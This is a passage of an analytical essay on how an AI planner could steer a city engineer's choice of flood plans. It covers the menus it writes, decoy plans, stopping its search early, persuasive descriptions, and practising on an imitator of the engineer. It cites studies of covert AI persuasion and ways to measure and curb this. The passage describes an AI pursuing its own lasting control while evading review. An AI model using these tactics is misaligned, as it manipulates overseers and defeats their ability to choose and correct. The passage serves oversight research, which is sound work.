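One reader also objected to the starting point of Cohen and Hutter's case, arguing that nobody has gained total control over humanity because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do with that much power. Another reader replied that most people want much less than that, and that people usually gain power gradually, among many others who can resist. The critic agreed that imitators were probably safe, but because they would lack extraordinary power rather than because they would have human motives. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the research organisation LawZero,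 similarly warns that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman abilities could be dangerous.

The lack of data matters less for most picks, because the engineer gains no power from the plan she chooses. Plan H puts the planner's software in charge of the gates, and she has no personal reason to want that. A version of H that made her the permanent controller of every floodgate on the river would give her one. Her past picks would include nothing like it, so an ordinary imitator would have to guess how she would respond, and a pessimistic imitator would have to ask her.

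## Does the planner still steer through the plans it puts forward?

Even if the city asked the engineer herself about every pick, leaving no imitator for the planner to exploit, she would still be choosing among plans the planner wrote. If plan H, with its automatic gates, is the best of a poor set, she will correctly pick it. The human-choice baseline may therefore just move the steering from the pick to the menu, meaning the plans the human sees, their order and their descriptions.

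### Splitting the total

KL divergence follows a chain rule that makes this objection exact. A planner first offers some menu, and someone then picks a plan from it. The probability of both events is the probability of the menu multiplied by the probability of the pick given that menu. The same is true of the baseline, and since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the divergence splits in two:

total steering = steering in the menu + average steering in the pick, given the menu.

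The first term compares the menus the planner offers with those an unsteered process would offer. The second compares the picks from each menu, averaged over the menus the planner offers. When the human chooses, her pick matches the baseline for every menu, so the second term is zero and the first is unchanged.

Suppose the planner always writes a menu in which every plan gives it a lasting job, while an unsteered process would write such a menu one time in 16. That is 4 bits of steering in the menu. If the planner also chooses from the menu, and always chooses a plan that the engineer would have chosen a quarter of the time, it adds 2 bits, for a total of 6. Letting the engineer choose removes those 2 bits but leaves the 4 in the menu.

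Some of the steering in a menu may never affect what the city builds, so the steering in the final plan can be smaller than the total, but never larger. Suppose engineers with an ordinary menu have a 1% chance of picking a plan that gives the planner a lasting job. Under the unsteered process, the city would end up with such a plan about 7% of the time, mostly because of loaded menus. With the planner, it always does. That difference comes to 3.8 bits, nearly all of the total 4 bits. But if the planner had only added a ninth plan that left the engineers' choice unchanged, its menus could differ greatly from the baseline while the city built the same thing.

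### A free choice of 95, 97 or 99

Votes on public budgets raise the same problem. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed a "setter", such as a school superintendent, who alone can propose a budget. Voters can accept the proposal or fall back on the status quo, usually set by law. The setter wants to spend as much as possible, so proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept.

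The same reasoning applies to a planner. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much of the flood system the planner's software would run. The reviewer is the city's engineer, and her ideal is 50. The status quo is 0, so she approves any plan above 0 and below 100, because it is closer to her ideal. The planner's target is 95, so it offers plans at 95, 97 and 99.

All three pass. The engineer freely picks 95 because it is closest to what she wants. A good imitator would have predicted this pick, and an auditor who looked only at the pick would measure no steering. Yet the planner gets exactly the result it was steering toward. The engineer ends up 45 points from her ideal, compared with 50 if she had done nothing.

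Much of the planner's power comes from the poor status quo. If the city already had a system at 30, only plans between 30 and 70 would pass. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that, as long as the status quo is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget that voters approve and may raise it. They draw the "seemingly perverse" conclusion that a large majority of voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them, because refusing the proposal then no longer means having no service at all.

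They suggested school budgets in Oregon as a test. The status quo there was based on a district's 1916 spending plus 6% a year, so it varied widely between districts for reasons outside the setter's control. A city can also improve its status quo on purpose. If the engineer keeps a modest design of her own ready, at 40 on the scale, the planner can't get past 60.

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. The two restrictions that matter here are that the setter knows exactly what voters want and that there is only one vote, so nobody can hold out for a better proposal. An engineer can often reject all three plans and ask for more, as the user of a coding agent can. That helps her if delay does her little harm. If each menu takes six months and the river floods every winter, she is in nearly the same position as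 the voters.

### A second planner

Suppose the city also asks a rival planner, which wants 20. If the rival offers 20, the engineer prefers it to 95, because it is 30 points from her ideal instead of 45. The first planner can win her back with 79, which is 29 points away, and the rival can reply with 22. Each new offer has to be closer to 50 than the last, until they reach 50 and neither planner can offer her anything better. Neither planner wanted that result, but each prefers it to losing.

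The rival may not need many rounds. Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2015) model legislatures in which the minority party has a guaranteed right to amend the majority party's proposal. If the rival planner could make a single amendment, a first planner that foresaw this would offer 50 straight away. If it offered 60, the rival would reply with 41, and the first planner would end up further from 95.

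All this depends on the engineer's ideal lying between the two planners' aims. If the rival aimed for 80, it would offer 80, and the first planner would have no reason to go lower, so the engineer would get 80. With two copies of the same model, the result would stay at 95. The developer who ran four coding agents on one task got four nearly identical plans, so there was little competition among the agents.

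Different planners may also share an aim. In a discussion of Drexler's essay on open agencies, one reader argues that even a system of mostly well-behaved agents would face immense pressure towards larger budgets. If every planner gains from a larger budget, they are all on the same side of the engineer's ideal. Another participant replies that the agents would keep each other honest, since people would stop using any agent they caught lying, and a lying agent could not count on ten or twenty unfamiliar agents to tell the same lie. That seems a fair answer to the worry about deception, but a planner that offers 95, 97 and 99 hasn't lied. The same participant estimates that cross-checking would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware.

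### Stopping early, and adding a plan nobody wants

A planner can steer without proposing anything extreme, by stopping its search at a convenient moment. Suppose each hour of search has a 10% chance of turning up a plan that the engineer would prefer to H. A planner that searches for twenty hours has an 88% chance of finding one. If it finds H early and stops after two hours, the chance is 19%. Every plan it offers is then genuine, and every description may be accurate, but the engineer probably never learns of the plan she would have liked best.

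Some evidence from ordinary life suggests that being on the list matters. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) uses browsing records from people who agreed to share them, and reports that AI assistants can, by naming brands, move users towards ones they had not engaged with before. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because nobody assigned the brands at random.

A planner can also make one plan look better by adding others. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices between products that differed in two respects. In one example, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and was rated 70. The researchers then added a decoy that also cost $1.80 but was rated 40. The decoy is plainly worse than the first beer, but not plainly worse than the second, which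 costs more.

Different students saw the lists with and without the decoy. Those who saw it chose the product it was meant to help more often, by an average of 9.2 percentage points across six kinds of product. The difference ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. Most theories of choice at the time implied that a new option could not make an existing one more popular. Among 93 students who chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers. Students picked the decoy itself about 2% of the time.

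A planner that favoured H could therefore add a decoy version of H with the same gates, weaker pumps and a higher price. The panel would approve it if it were affordable, legal and able to hold back the flood. Suppose the decoy raised the engineers' chance of picking H from 1% to 4%. A planner that always picked H would then score 4.64 bits instead of 6.64, because the baseline is based on what people would pick from the menu they are given, including the decoy.

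Huber and colleagues warn that the choices they tested were very simple, and that people may not notice that one option is worse than another when there are more options or features. A decoy among eight long flood plans might have no effect. But they also suggest that people might still react to the range of prices or qualities on a list, which is easy to take in at a glance.

### Experiments on steering people's choices

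People who had thought about how choices go wrong designed the students' decoys. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead used a machine to find weaknesses in how people choose, in three steps.

1. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple game, using data from 484 players.
2. They trained a second system, the adversary, to steer that network towards a chosen option. It could practise as often as it needed to without involving any people.
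3. They let the adversary run the game for 157 new players.

Each player repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could choose when to assign them. In simulations, it rewarded its target square early on, then assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it. Real players chose the target 70% of the time.

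In another game, people had to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones, and the adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. A third adversary played the trustee in an investment game, where it returned generous shares at first and much less once people trusted it. When the researchers gave it the aim of equal earnings instead, it narrowed the gap between the players' earnings, so the method can also be used for good aims.

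These were fast games with small rewards, very different from spending six hours reading flood plans. Still, the first two steps should worry anyone who builds an imitator of the city's engineer. The city would use the imitator to measure steering, but a planner with access to it could practise on it by trying thousands of menus until one led the imitated engineer to pick H.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested choices from a list and separated the effect of order from the effect of description. The 2,012 participants, all frequent readers, chose an e-book from a real catalogue and could keep it. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so a random choice would be a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to one of five leading AI models. The last column shows how accurately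 people identified the promoted books, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chat, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
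| Chat model told to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Order alone had little effect on people's choices, but what the model said about the books had a large effect. Labels did not significantly reduce that effect. Concealing the persuasion weakened it, but people still chose sponsored books twice as often as expected by chance, and only 14.6% of them reported any bias.

An auditor could detect concealed promotion much better than the readers did. If she knew which books were sponsored and correctly guessed how often readers chose them when they were promoted, she would need only about 41 choices, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 that there was concealed promotion. This is possible because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so without steering, readers would choose sponsored books 20% of the time. A planner's favourite flood plans aren't assigned at random, so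 she would have to estimate how often people would have chosen them if they had been described neutrally.

Other trials have kept the options fixed and varied only the adviser's goal. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people considered imaginary problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, before and after talking to an AI adviser. When the adviser secretly promoted a harmful option, people moved to a harmful choice in around 60% of the financial cases. With a neutral adviser, they did so in 28% of cases according to the paper's results section, or 36% according to its abstract. In emotional problems, such as handling a conflict, the figures were about 42% with the manipulative adviser and 13% with the neutral one.

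Giving the adviser a list of established psychological tactics made little difference to these rates, so a hidden goal was enough to produce them. Most people also found the manipulative advisers helpful. Real stakes might have made people more careful, but the book study suggests that small stakes don't remove the effect.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found more varied results among 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and compared it with cards that presented equally one-sided information. On public policy and finance, the model generally changed beliefs more than the cards did. On health, the model was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences when it had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. Results in India also differed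 from those in the other two countries.

Talking to an AI model doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants they might win £97 and asked how much they would give to charity. People planned to give £25.80 on average after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. The differences were not statistically significant, even though people found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice.

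ChatGPT had no covert goal in that study. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it advised participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers did. A leaning that a model shows when it answers alone may therefore not appear in its advice. This is mildly reassuring about accidental leanings, but it doesn't tell us much about a planner that pursues an aim.

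### Taking the levers away

In the book study, neutral descriptions removed most of the chat model's influence, which is a good reason to have a separate system describe the plans. Drexler expects plan descriptions to be outside the planner anyway, because other systems have to read them to carry out the plans. He also considers a badly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

If the separate writer knows only what the planner reports, it can remove the flattering adjectives from H but can't mention a maintenance contract that the planner left out. The city could measure how much the planner's wording matters by letting the planner describe a random half of the plans on each menu and comparing how often engineers pick from each half.

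Checking the planner's own descriptions for manipulative language is a weaker remedy. In Akbulut and colleagues' study of public policy, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the covert goal. Both versions changed people's views about equally well, so a filter that caught most of the tactics might leave most of the steering in place.

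Listing the plans in random order takes almost no effort and stops the planner from putting its favourite first. Anyone can check the order if the random numbers come from a public source. But order had the smallest effect in the book study, and shuffling does nothing about decoys, descriptions or missing plans. A program could remove decoys by striking out any plan that is worse than another on every measure the city records. That would remove the version of H with weaker pumps and a higher price, unless the planner gave it some trivial advantage. To deal with early stopping, the city can fix the length of the search beforehand and ask to see everything the planner found, or a random sample of it.

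One could also try to keep the planner from knowing whom it has to convince. In the setter model, this would leave the planner worse off. Suppose it knows only that the engineer's ideal lies between 30 and 70, with every value equally likely. A plan at 95 would then fail review 44% of the time and leave the city at 0. If the planner wants to end up as close to 95 as possible on average, its best offer is 70, which passes seven times in eight. An engineer whose ideal is 50 would end up 20 points from it instead of 45.

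Dezfouli and colleagues' results suggest that this would help, but only partly. In their simulation of play against humans, an adversary that had learned to steer an artificial learner got its target choice 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for one that had practised on a model of humans. However, the adversary that timed the rare shapes had no information about the individual player and still caused extra errors, so general knowledge of people was enough. A planner trained on large amounts of human writing will have plenty of that knowledge, and the city can't remove all of it, because the planner needs information about what people want to write plans worth reading. The city could more realistically keep the engineer's records and the imitator away from the planner.

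### The menu needs a baseline too

These remedies reduce steering in the menu, but to measure what remains we need the first term of the chain rule, and for that we need to know which menu an unsteered process would have offered. The obvious candidate is the menu careful humans would have written. It is a definite standard, and the city could check it by asking engineers to write some plans.

The human baseline contains no superhuman plans. No engineer would have written the riverbed treatments, so a menu that included one would score infinite steering, even if the planner were honest. If engineers would instead write such a plan once in a billion attempts, the score would be about 30 bits. As with the Sudoku puzzle, a limit that allowed that plan would also allow an equally rare self-serving one. Under a strict limit, the planner would write only what the city's own engineers would have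 written, though it would write it faster.

Another possible baseline is the menu of plans that other planners would have offered. This allows for plans beyond human ability, but it misses any tendency the planners share. Suppose that half of the plans from every company's planner give the planner a lasting job, while only 5% of engineers' plans give software such a role. Each planner then scores zero against the other planners, but about 1.2 bits per plan against the engineers. Some of that difference may come from steering, and some may arise because software now runs floodgates better than people do. The city could report both figures, treating the first as probably too low and the second as probably too high, but neither comparison separates the planner's aims from its ability.

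The engineer could also choose between several menus before choosing a plan. The chain rule then gives one term for the set of menus, one for the choice of a menu and one for the choice of a plan. Her two choices set the last two terms to zero and leave the first unchanged. Letting her choose between sets of menus as well would have the same result. However many choices she makes, something she didn't choose comes before them, whether that is the planner's training or the designer's decision about who counts as a careful human.

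This regress is less serious than it looks, because steering at an early stage doesn't have to affect the final choice. The first planner could steer the menu heavily by filling most of it with plans at 95 and above. But if one plan at 50 reached the engineer from somewhere else, she would pick that, and the planner's steering would have no effect on the city. The menu can be steered as long as it includes a plan close to what she wants.

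### When moving the steering is a gain

A defender of the human-choice baseline can accept that some steering moves from the choice among plans to the menu of plans and still count this as progress, because people can read the menu and argue about it before anything happens. The table shows when that is right in the setter model, on the scale from 0 to 100, where the engineer wants 50, the first planner wants 95 and the rival wants 20.

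| Who makes the pick | One planner | Two planners |
|---|---|---|
| The first planner | 95 | 95 |
| The engineer | 95 | 50 |

The city gains only when the engineer chooses and there is a second source of plans. Letting the engineer choose changes nothing if there is only one planner, and adding a rival doesn't help if the first planner makes the choice, since that planner will always take its own plan. The second source could be another machine, but the engineer's own design, a competing firm or a good status quo would also limit what the planner could get.

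Whoever supplies the alternatives has to know enough to write them. It is harder to notice that a plan is missing than to criticise a bad one on the menu, because somebody has to think of the missing plan first. Many engineering firms could write alternatives for river walls and barriers. Perhaps only another planner of similar ability could do so for the riverbed chemistry, and then the city depends on the two planners having different aims. The city also needs time to wait for the alternatives, which it doesn't have in the middle of a flood.

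Letting a person choose among the plans can even make steering harder to contest, because people tend to stand by what they chose. In Salvi and colleagues' study, participants could swap their chosen book for a dollar. Those the model had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others did. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, and most of those who had kept theirs still did. An engineer who has spent six hours choosing among 95, 97 and 99 may likewise defend 95 as her own decision, so a council member who suspects the planner of steering would have to argue against her as well.
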